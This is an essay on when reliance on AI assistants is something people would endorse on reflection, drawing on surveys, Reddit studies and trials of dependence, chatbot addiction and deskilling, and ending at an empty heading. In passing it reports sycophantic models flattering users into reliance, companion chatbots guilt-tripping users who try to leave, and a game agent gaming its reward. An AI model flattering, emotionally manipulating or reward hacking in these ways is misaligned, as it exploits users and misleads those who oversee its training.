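# Dependence on helpful AI, and whether people would endorse it on reflection

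## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, write text and code, give advice and keep people company. People who get useful help from an assistant tend to keep using it, and some arrange their work or their evenings around it. Much of this use is harmless, but some is probably harmful, and anyone who builds or regulates these systems needs a way to tell the difference.

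On 22 January 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, announced a new constitution for the model, a long document used in training that describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude. *Claude’s Constitution* includes a test for reliance on AI: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." It gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and might not want a lesson in how to write it.

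Anthropic adds that the situation is different if the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in her interest. Its example is emotional support, which Claude can provide while making clear that it matters for her to have other good sources of support.

The words "reliance", "endorse" and "would" can each be read in more than one way. Their meanings need to be settled before the practical problem of how developers turn such a sentence into the behaviour of a product.

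### Reliance and dependence

To rely on something is to use it for a task and plan on it being available. Someone who asks a chatbot one idle question uses it without relying on it, because they aren't planning on having it later. But if they take a job on the assumption that a chatbot will draft the reports, they rely on it even before it has drafted any.

Alonso (2014) argues in *What is reliance?* that reliance is an attitude whose aim is to guide thought and action sensibly, given a person's ends. Alonso adds that people typically form and revise reliance for practical reasons, unlike beliefs. A commuter can rely on a bus that she half expects to be late if she has no better way to get to work. If Alonso is right, a person can also rely on an assistant whose accuracy she doubts, and showing her a list of its errors may not change what she does.

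Dependence is reliance that is hard to end because a person's abilities, habits, feelings or circumstances have adjusted to it. Ordinary English uses the word more loosely. In *What Does It Mean To Depend On Someone?* (2024), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, a traveller "depends" on a friend for a lift to the airport and on her partner to water the plants. By this definition she only relies on them, assuming she could call a taxi if the friend cancelled. Help sometimes leaves people more able to do without it. After years of reminders from her mother, which she did not appreciate at the time, the same traveller no longer needs to be reminded to pack an extra layer.

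Researchers and users disagree about what "dependence" on AI covers. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 chatbot users in the United States aged 18 to 25, and 74 agreed that they were dependent. But their scores on existing scales of AI dependence did not classify them as dependent. Much of the earlier work borrows from clinical accounts of addiction, whereas the participants described constant use, saving effort, handing over tasks, and feeling their own abilities waste away. Even among the 74, the median answer on whether they used chatbots to manage their feelings was 2 on a five-point scale. The study recruited through a newsletter for interns and through Prolific, a site for paid survey-takers, so its figure of 74 is not a reliable estimate for young Americans in general. Still, the mismatch between the scales and users' own accounts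 is a good reason to define dependence by what people lose by stopping rather than by symptoms of addiction.

Dependence, so defined, is not bad in itself. Most people depend on electricity and would approve of doing so. Anthropic similarly accepts some dependence on AI for information and advice, comparing it to dependence on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. But the source has to be reliable, and people's trust has to respond to whether it is. This requirement seems different from endorsement on reflection, since a person might approve of relying on a source that is usually wrong if she never found out. The two requirements are more alike if her reflection has to include the facts about the source.

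### Endorsement on reflection

Endorsement on reflection is the approval a person gives, or would give, after considering a practice, its causes and its effects. The idea comes from philosophical work on autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes one account in which a person's desires and values are truly her own when she identifies with or endorses them as a result of critical reflection.

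The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes two meanings of "identifies with": acknowledging that a desire is part of oneself, and approving of it. A smoker may acknowledge his craving, as he might acknowledge a bad temper, and still wish it gone. In this report, only approval counts as endorsement. A user who says "I'm hooked, that's just how I am" has described her habit without endorsing it.

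The same encyclopedia entry treats addicted smokers as people who generally govern themselves, though some cannot control their smoking. Endorsement can likewise vary from one activity to another. A person can approve of relying on an AI assistant for her tax return and disapprove of relying on it for company. So it makes little sense to ask whether she endorses "using AI" in general, and the test has to be applied to each practice separately.

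Reflection here covers the causes of the practice as well as its effects, because some philosophers hold that whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on how she came to have it. A woman who enjoys opening an app every morning may well think differently of the habit once she learns that its makers tried thousands of variants to find the one that would bring her back, even though the habit itself hasn't changed. Philosophers also disagree about whether the reflection that counts is that of the person as she is now or that of an imagined, better-informed version of her, and both views have problems.

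The word "would" makes the endorsement hypothetical. Hardly anyone reviews their reliance on a piece of software, so in most cases the user, the developer, or the assistant in the middle of a conversation has to guess what the user would conclude. A wrong guess can mean approving reliance that the user would reject, or withholding help that they would, on reflection, have been glad of.

### Present approval, reflective approval and benefit

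Three questions about a person's reliance on an assistant are easy to confuse: whether she approves of it now, whether she would approve of it if she reflected, and whether it is good for her.

The answers can differ. A man may resent his phone's reminders to take his pills, even though he would approve of them as soon as he thought about it. A gambler may know the odds and what the habit has done to him, think it all through, and still endorse a life of gambling that is ruining him. Anyone who thinks some things are bad for people whatever their considered opinion would say that he endorses, on reflection, something that harms him.

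Similar distinctions appear in work on what AI systems should aim at. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes an agent that does what a person's behaviour reveals she prefers from one that does what she would want if she were rational and informed. *Position* (2024), in its summary of Gabriel's scheme, also lists an agent that does what is objectively best for her. The match is not exact, because revealed preference concerns conduct, and a person can go back to something every day without approving of it even at the time.

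Gabriel gives several reasons to distrust behavior as a guide. People choose things that harm them because they do not know the consequences, are addicted, or give the future far too little weight. Their preferences are also adaptive, meaning they adjust what they want to what they can get. Someone who has had little may come to want little, so a system that learned from her choices would keep giving her little.

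Anthropic's short passage on reliance touches on all three questions. It mentions a desire the person has expressed, what she would endorse on reflection, and her "genuine interest". The answers usually agree, but the passage doesn't rank them for cases where they conflict. Judging by her present approval would let almost any product that people enjoy pass, while judging by her benefit would let the assistant, or the company behind it, overrule her about her own life. Endorsement on reflection is attractive because it seems to avoid both results. It can condemn what she is doing now, but only by standards she would accept as her own. The main philosophical difficulty with the test is whether it can do this without moving towards one of the other two.

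### Three invented cases

Three people will help to keep the discussion concrete. All of them are invented.

The first is a programmer who asks an assistant for code, checks that it runs, and moves on. She does not want to learn to write it. She is like the person in Anthropic's example, except that programming is her job, and the test seems to fit her case well. She may well be able to do more with the assistant than she ever could have alone. But after a few years, she may also be unable to do her job when the assistant is down.

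The next case is a man who has an AI assistant write every message he sends to his family, including birthday greetings, condolences and replies to his daughter. Danaher's *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* describes using assistants for tasks like searching, scheduling and messaging as "algorithmic outsourcing", which means getting an algorithm to do something on one's behalf. Outsourcing a condolence letter seems different from outsourcing a calendar entry, though it is harder to say exactly how. The arrangement also affects the man's family, and nobody has asked them about it.

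In the last example, a woman talks every night to an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner. She looks forward to these conversations. In interviews reported in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of such companions described messages in which the companion said it needed them. One participant's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love, and some companions presented themselves as the only ones who truly understood the user. What the woman would think of her conversations on reflection could easily depend on whether her companion sends messages like these.

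Some of these cases are more common than others. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which writing made up 23.9% of use, while relationships or personal reflection came up in 1.9% of messages. These figures come from a general-purpose assistant, so they are weak evidence about apps that people download for companionship.

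### An argument for worry

People who worry about reliance on AI often have something like the following argument in mind. It is a reconstruction, and any one author may hold only part of it.

1. Help from an AI system changes people's abilities, habits or wants.
2. What makes people return to a system, or rate it well, can differ from what they would endorse on reflection.
3. Developers train their systems, and sell them, on return visits and ratings.
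4. So some widespread reliance on AI systems will be of a kind that people would reject on reflection.

Each premise has something behind it, and one can doubt each of them.

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most used AI for practical help rather than company, with 84.4% naming productivity as their most frequent use. Compared with the control group, those who abstained for two weeks became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Participants wrote that they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. The effect on loneliness was small (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), but it was still there two weeks after people had gone back to AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). This looks like evidence that ordinary, practical help alters social habits. A sceptic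 could reply that people who start asking colleagues for help again within a fortnight can't have lost much of the habit, although people who sign up for such a study may be those who find it easiest to stop using AI.

The gap between what people like and what they would endorse is easiest to see in sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that, on general requests for personal advice, eleven AI models explicitly affirmed what a user had done 47% more often on average than human responses did. In two studies of the effect on users, sycophantic responses made people more convinced that they were in the right and less inclined to repair their relationships, and people trusted and relied on the AI more. Many people would probably reject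 this reliance if they understood it, but these findings don't establish that. Some may want a supporter more than a judge, and say so after thinking about it.

According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers' existing training efforts rely heavily on human preferences, for example by giving users what their choices or clicks suggest they want. One common method uses a preference model, a second model that learns to predict which responses people prefer and supplies the reward during training. A system trained on any such reward may become good only at earning it. Gabriel describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points and went round in circles, collecting a high score without finishing the race.

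Still, a company could train on ratings of individual responses without trying to bring users back. Anthropic says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because of the value they get and not out of compulsion. It also says that Claude is central to its commercial success, and warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals. The stated aim is therefore only weak evidence against the premise until somebody checks whether the product meets it.

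The conclusion adds the word "widespread". Use is widespread. A Pew survey covered in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. But using a chatbot is not the same as relying on it, and the premises establish only that what brings people back *can* differ from what they would endorse. For the conclusion's "will" to follow, the difference has to be common, it has to occur in the same uses that change people, and nothing else (complaints, competition, a developer's restraint) can cancel it out. The conclusion also concerns what people would reject and leaves open whether they could stop. The woman with the companion might give it up in a week if she came to disapprove of it. The programmer might approve of every line she has delegated and still find that she can no longer work without AI.

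## When reliance becomes dependence

A programmer who can no longer work without AI depends on it, and a woman who would miss her AI companion may too, but they would lose different things by stopping. Reliance can be hard to end for at least four reasons. People may have lost the ability to do the task themselves, or never acquired it. They may use AI out of habit, or crave it when they go without. They may be emotionally attached to it. Or they may have nothing else to turn to. Most cases involve several of these, and the remedy depends on which ones. For example, a course can restore a skill, but it won't do much for someone grieving the loss of a companion.

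### What makes stopping costly

A short-sighted woman can't drive without her glasses. Giving them up would be hard because she has few other ways to see properly, and contact lenses or surgery may not suit her. She doesn't crave them, few people grieve over a broken pair, and wearing them hasn't weakened her eyes.

Insulin is a more extreme case, since someone with type 1 diabetes dies without it. It doesn't quite fit the definition of dependence as reliance to which something in a person's life has adjusted, because the person needed insulin before the first injection. It still seems sensible to count it, because there is no alternative. But the poor fit suggests that it is useful to ask of any aid whether stopping would leave the person worse off than never having started. For insulin and spectacles the answer is more or less no, because they meet a need that was already there.

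The answer is less clear with digital maps. A driver who has followed spoken directions for ten years may know her own city less well than she would have without them. She also opens the app out of habit, even on the way to work. Alternatives have become scarcer too, because friends who used to explain the way now send a pin on a map. That change would affect her even if she had never used a digital map.

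A long marriage has all four features. One spouse has forgotten how to do the taxes and the other never learned to cook, they share a hundred small habits, they love each other, and neither would find it easy to start again at sixty. Few people think this counts against marriage. If a man could lose his wife and carry on the next morning as though nothing had happened, most people would think less of the marriage. So people can value an attachment partly because it would be hard to lose. But a wife who stays because she has no money of her own has good reason to resent that part of her dependence, however much she loves her husband.

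Like the spouse, the woman who talks to an AI companion every night has the habit, and she may be attached and have few friends to call. But a married couple usually depend on each other, and each can hurt the other by leaving. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, quote a user who liked that an AI can't be hurt or disappointed as a person can. They also reproduce a message in which Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, warned users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". The company thereby made leaving feel worse than it otherwise would have.

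### The defence of dependence

Several philosophers have argued that dependence is not a defect in itself. Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) starts from the fact that people depend on others in childhood, in illness and usually in old age. They learn to reason for themselves only because other people fed, protected and taught them first. MacIntyre concludes that a good life needs virtues of acknowledged dependence, which include knowing how to receive help as well as give it.

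In *Love's Labor* (1999), Eva Kittay criticises theories of equality that treat society as an association of independent adults. Such theories leave out people who can't look after themselves and the people, mostly women, who look after them. Kittay writes partly as the mother of a daughter with severe cognitive disabilities. Some people will never be independent, and a theory that counted their lives as failures for that reason would be a poor one.

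Disability activists in the independent living movement redefine independence as control over the help one gets, rather than doing things unaided. On this view, a man who directs a paid assistant to dress him in ten minutes and then leaves for work may be more independent than one who spends two hours getting dressed alone.

If these writers are right, it is a mistake to criticise the programmer merely because she can't work without her assistant, and some complaints about dependence on AI seem to amount to little more than that. But their defence shows only that dependence can be part of a good life, not which kinds of dependence are. Kittay and MacIntyre mostly discuss dependence that nobody can avoid, whereas most adults could get by without a chatbot. They also have in mind carers who owe something to the person in their care and often love them. A company that runs a companion app owes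 its customers much less.

The independent living movement's standard gives more guidance. The programmer chooses the task, checks the result, and can change suppliers. The woman with the companion chooses when to talk, but the company decides how the companion speaks, what it remembers, and whether it will exist next year. MacIntyre's account suggests also considering whether the dependence helps the person become more capable, which matters most for children. Good parents want their children to need them less over time. A company that earns money from use has a reason to want people to need it more, although it may not act on it.

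### Whether attachment to chatbots is addiction

People who worry about companion chatbots often describe them as addictive. The usual framework comes from the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who identified six components of behavioural addiction, meaning addiction to an activity as opposed to a substance:

- Salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts.
- Mood modification: she uses it to change how she feels.
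- Tolerance: she needs more of it to get the same effect.
- Withdrawal: she feels bad when she has to go without.
- Conflict: it interferes with other parts of her life.
- Relapse: she tries to cut down and can't.

Someone newly in love would meet most of these conditions. She thinks about him all day, sees him to cheer herself up, mopes when he is away, neglects her work, and goes back to him after swearing that she wouldn't. The components therefore describe many kinds of intense involvement, and an addiction requires something more, such as lasting harm or a real loss of control. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder, as Shen and colleagues summarise it, requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities, and continued play despite bad consequences, typically over twelve months. AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis, according to *Are you addicted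 to your AI chatbot?* (UBC News, 2026), the University of British Columbia's account of the research by Shen's team.

Shen and colleagues looked for the six components in posts and comments from fourteen Reddit forums. They searched for words like "addiction", "hooked" and "dependence", and kept 334 entries in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. Among the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55.3% described salience, 32.0% conflict, 22.8% relapse, 19.3% withdrawal and 14.2% mood modification. One user reported that doing anything other than chatting made their chest hurt, and that they reinstalled the app every time they deleted it.

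Shen and colleagues did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time. Some users did spend longer with the chatbot, but the more noticeable pattern was that they opened extra conversations or brought it new kinds of task. The researchers suggest that this wider use may itself be a form of tolerance. That might be right, but people also find new uses for good tools. If that counts as tolerance, the concept no longer separates addiction from finding something useful.

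Users depended on AI for different things. Shen and colleagues classed 125 cases as escapist roleplay, 86 as attachment to a companion, and 13 as compulsive question-asking. The remedies that helped seemed to vary by group. Simply trying to break the habit helped in 13 reports and failed in 15. Among roleplayers, hobbies and other outlets such as drawing or writing stories helped in 18 of 19 reports. Making friends offline helped all four companion users who mentioned it, but none of the three roleplayers who did. The numbers are tiny and come from people who chose to write about their attempts, but they fit the idea that people give up different things when they stop.

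A similar study of teenagers, from Drexel University, appeared alongside Shen's at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) analysed 318 posts from the Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. They found examples of all six components. In 18.9% of the posts, teenagers were frustrated by use they saw as excessive but couldn't stop. In 13.5% they described feeling attached to their characters, in 4.7% they had relapsed, and in 1.6% their use had grown. Some wrote about skipping meals or classes.

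Namvarpour and colleagues also count being upset by changes to the site (6.9%) as withdrawal, which seems too broad, since viewers get upset when their favourite series is cancelled and aren't considered dependent on it. Some teenagers stopped without much struggle. In 18 posts they described using the site less once they had new friends, a partner or other priorities, and in 17 they described leaving because stricter filters made the characters boring. For at least some of them, the site seems to have filled a gap, and they lost interest once something else filled it.

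Both studies have a serious selection problem. The Drexel team found its posts by searching for terms such as "addict", "obsess", "unhealthy" and "I can't live without", so its sample can't show how common addiction is. Namvarpour and colleagues accept that their sample may contain too many teenagers who had recognised a problem and wanted to talk about it. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) looked instead at Reddit discussions of emotional support and found many users who reported benefits, along with some worry about dependency. They also warn that people who post on Reddit may not represent other users.

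The evidence is also somewhat circular. Both teams used Griffiths's components to sort their findings, and Shen's team had already used definitions of behavioural addiction to judge which search results were relevant when choosing its forums. The match between the posts and the model is therefore weak evidence that the model is right.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) dispute the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". According to Shen and colleagues, they object that researchers have too little evidence of negative consequences or impaired functioning. The Reddit posts provide some of that evidence. If even a few dozen are truthful, chatbot use accompanies real disruption in some people's lives. But the posts don't show that the chatbot caused the disruption, or that the users have a distinct disorder. In Shen's sample, 22 roleplayers described a history of maladaptive daydreaming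 (fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life), and 23 companion users described loneliness. Someone may use a companion heavily because they are already lonely, and would have been unhappy in any case. It seems likely that some people use chatbots compulsively and suffer for it, but nobody has yet shown that this is a new kind of addiction.

People can stay attached to a chatbot even when they clearly understand what it is. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, drew on 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers and found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress. According to UBC News, Shen's team suggests that chatbots could remind users that they are not human. That may help people who are confused, but it won't do much for someone who already knows and is attached anyway. The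 Reddit finding also suggests that a person can know the facts, think them through, disapprove of her own attachment, and still be attached.

### What the trials found

Trials avoid some of these problems, because the researchers decide who gets which chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI report a four-week trial with 981 participants. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Milton and colleagues highlight the finding that longer use predicted more loneliness, more emotional dependence and more problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may simply have talked more. Like a survey, then, the trial can't show that longer use caused these outcomes.

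Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised how hard a chatbot tried to befriend its user. They trained a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes. Adding the vector made the chatbot joke, claim feelings and experiences of its own, and show an interest in the user. Subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. They multiplied the vector by a number λ between −1 and +1 to produce five versions, with the ordinary model at λ = 0.

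In the main trial, 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK census, talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

Kirk and colleagues asked whether *liking*, the pleasure a person takes in something, would diverge from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out or keep going. The two usually go together, but a man can feel driven to check his phone forty times a day and enjoy none of it. Some researchers think this separation is central to addiction.

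Participants' liking for the friendly versions did fade. After the first conversation, they rated the friendly versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because ratings of the cold versions had risen. Participants did not rate the friendly versions as more helpful (a difference of 0.22 points, 95% CI −1.85 to 2.29).

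The main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how sad participants felt each week when the conversations ended. It averaged 6.04 points higher with the friendly versions. It also rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and rose faster with friendlier ones. By the end, people who had used the friendly versions scored 5.83 points higher (95% CI 3.20 to 8.46) on how inclined they were to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single conversation made no detectable difference a month later. Meanwhile, participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by.

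Liking and wanting diverged on average, but only slightly. Ratings of how engaging the friendly versions were fell by only 0.17 points per session. Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access. That distress is a rather indirect sign of craving, since people are often a little sad when a choir or an evening class finishes, even if they enjoyed the last few meetings less than the first.

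The same caution applies to the most striking figure, that 23.0% of participants showed "signals of dependency formation", meaning they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues sorted every participant into one of four profiles, so ordinary ups and downs would put some people in this one. The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more fell into the dependency profile (odds ratio 1.28, p = 0.025). When the conversations were also emotional, it was one more for every 11 (odds ratio 1.70, p = 0.002). These effects are modest, but they came from ten minutes a day with a research chatbot, and many people spend far longer with a companion they chose.

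Participants also gained little in return. The friendly versions improved mood just after a conversation by 2.53 points more than the cold ones did, but this benefit shrank over the month. They made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% CI −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, 95% CI −0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed their feelings for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that this difference arose because talking about politics helped a little and talking about feelings didn't.

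Attachment was strongest at moderate friendliness, around λ = 0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 sits at about λ = 0.28, and that models have been growing friendlier. Developers often train models on ratings of single conversations, where friendliness looks most attractive. This supports the second premise of the argument for worry, because first-day ratings overstate how highly people will think of a model after a month, even if nobody asks them to reflect on it.

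### Dependence without craving

Both the Reddit studies and the trial by Kirk and colleagues look for craving or attachment. Most of the young adults who called themselves dependent in the survey by Milton and colleagues meant something else, and only five of the 74 used chatbots for anything like companionship. On average, they disagreed that they felt uneasy or upset when they couldn't use one. The things they handed over to chatbots included their learning, their decisions and some of their dealings with other people.

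The survey didn't test whether the abilities participants felt they were losing had actually faded. One participant wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot", but added that, logically, they knew they could learn new things without one. This loss is slightly different from the four at the start, because this person may still have the ability but have lost confidence in it. That is enough to make stopping feel hard.

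Another participant, a programmer, had noticed their coding skills weakening as they spent more time reviewing code and less time writing it. They also felt pressure to work faster, and spending hours on a problem without help no longer seemed worth it. Other people's adjustment to AI makes it hard to stop as much as the programmer's own does. Even if the programmer kept every skill, they might find it hard to go back, because the people around them now expect work at the speed of someone with an assistant.

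If dependence usually looks like this, conversation length is a poor guide to it. The users who described themselves as dependent typically turned to chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how long their sessions lasted. Some US states require companion chatbots to display a warning after three hours of use, but a student who asks an assistant forty quick questions a day and no longer starts an essay without it would never see that warning.

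## Which lost skills matter

A student who can't start an essay without an assistant has probably lost an ability, or never gained it. But people have handed mental work to tools for thousands of years, and they regret very little of it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates criticizes writing through a story in which the god Theuth offers it to Thamus, king of Egypt, as a cure for forgetfulness. Thamus replies that writing will make people more forgetful, because they will rely on it and stop exercising their memories. He adds that readers will hear of many things without learning them, and will seem wise when they aren't.

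In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus warns that writing will weaken people's memory, and he was probably right. Some singers in societies without writing could perform poems thousands of lines long, and hardly anyone can do that now. The usual reply is that writing was worth this loss because it preserved ideas, including Thamus's warning, and made modern science possible.

Most people would accept this reply on reflection, at least about memory. It is less convincing about the rest of the complaint. Someone who wrongly thinks himself wise has lost track of what he knows, so his opinion that the trade was worth it is weak evidence that it was.

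### Tools as part of an ability

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers offer a more radical defence of tools in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what Inga's memory does for her, and that a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count as thinking outside it. On their view, Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook.

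If this is right, the programmer who can't work without her assistant may not have lost an ability. Her ability now includes the assistant, much as Otto's memory includes his notebook. Doing badly without it would no more count against her ability than doing badly after a blow to the head would count against Inga's.

Clark and Chalmers apply this only to some tools. Otto's notebook counts because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, although they are unsure whether this is necessary.

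An AI assistant meets these conditions less well. It is easy to consult, but the company that runs it can change it, raise the price or withdraw it, while Otto's notebook is under his own control. Brains are not always reliable either, so an occasional outage may not matter much. Trust is a bigger problem. Otto can sensibly trust his notebook without checking because he wrote it, whereas an assistant gives its user answers she has never considered. The more automatically she accepts them, the better the assistant qualifies as part of her mind, but the more harm its mistakes can do.

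The extended mind thesis gives a good reason not to treat every failure to do something without a tool as a loss. But that reason holds only while the tool is available and trustworthy. Researchers have tested what happens when they take the tool away and when it is wrong.

### Learning less with help

People may do worse for a while after AI help stops even if they still have the skill, perhaps because they expected the help to continue. To show a lasting loss, researchers would have to find people who once had the skill and test them again some time after the help ended. Very few studies of AI have done this.

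The best evidence about schoolwork comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). In the experiment, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey practised mathematics in four ninety-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

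During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while those who had used GPT Tutor avoided most of this harm. Bastani and colleagues think the GPT Base students had used the tool as a crutch. Since the students were there to learn the material, the result is best read as a failure to acquire a skill. The study doesn't show whether they caught up later, and the sessions covered only about 15% of one semester's curriculum.

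GPT Tutor more than doubled grades in practice, but afterwards it mainly just avoided doing damage. Other AI help has taught people something. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 participants in which people who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help. The harm seems to come from getting the answer without doing the work, which students can also do by copying from a friend.

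In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people much more like the invented programmer. They recruited 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, and the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

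The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.74, p = 0.01), and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the other group learned this skill by making mistakes. Its median member ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some members spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the AI.

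How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four participants who had it write all their code finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so those who learned more may simply have been more curious.

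Like the Turkish students, these programmers failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one they already had. It is not obvious that they should have cared, because they were earning a flat fee, Shen and Tamkin had told them to work as fast as possible, and they might never need Trio again. Yet some in the AI group wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or that they wished they had paid more attention. This is weak evidence of regret, since only a quarter of participants left any comment, but it concerns the same kind of help that the programmer in Anthropic's example wants.

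Two larger studies follow people for years, though neither is an experiment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of interactions with a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and concludes that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. These contests forbid AI, so one explanation is that the AI users who qualify are those who used it to practise rather than to replace practice.

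### Losing a skill already learned

Doctors provide a better test of whether people lose skills they once had. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 specialists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen, which they then used on some days and not others. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after.

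The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the change and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the fall, some patients left with growths that the same doctor would have spotted a few months earlier.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the gap from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect how much they find. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below the unaided rate before the AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant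 after adjustment. Different patients or busier doctors could explain lower rates both with and without the AI.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the study shows only that the doctors did worse when they were temporarily without it, which doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill. The unaided days came in the middle of a period when the doctors were using AI regularly, so they may have been just as skilled as before but less attentive on days without it.

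*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing for a lasting loss. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate.

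For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% CI 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland the figure was 0.69, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway. However, the Norwegian measure ignores polyps under 5 mm. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, much of AI's benefit comes from detecting very small growths, and doctors could have become worse at spotting those without the measure showing it. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase. The Norwegian study, the best test so far of whether experts permanently lose a skill by using AI, found no loss, but it involved 13 people and one narrow skill.

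### Giving up sooner

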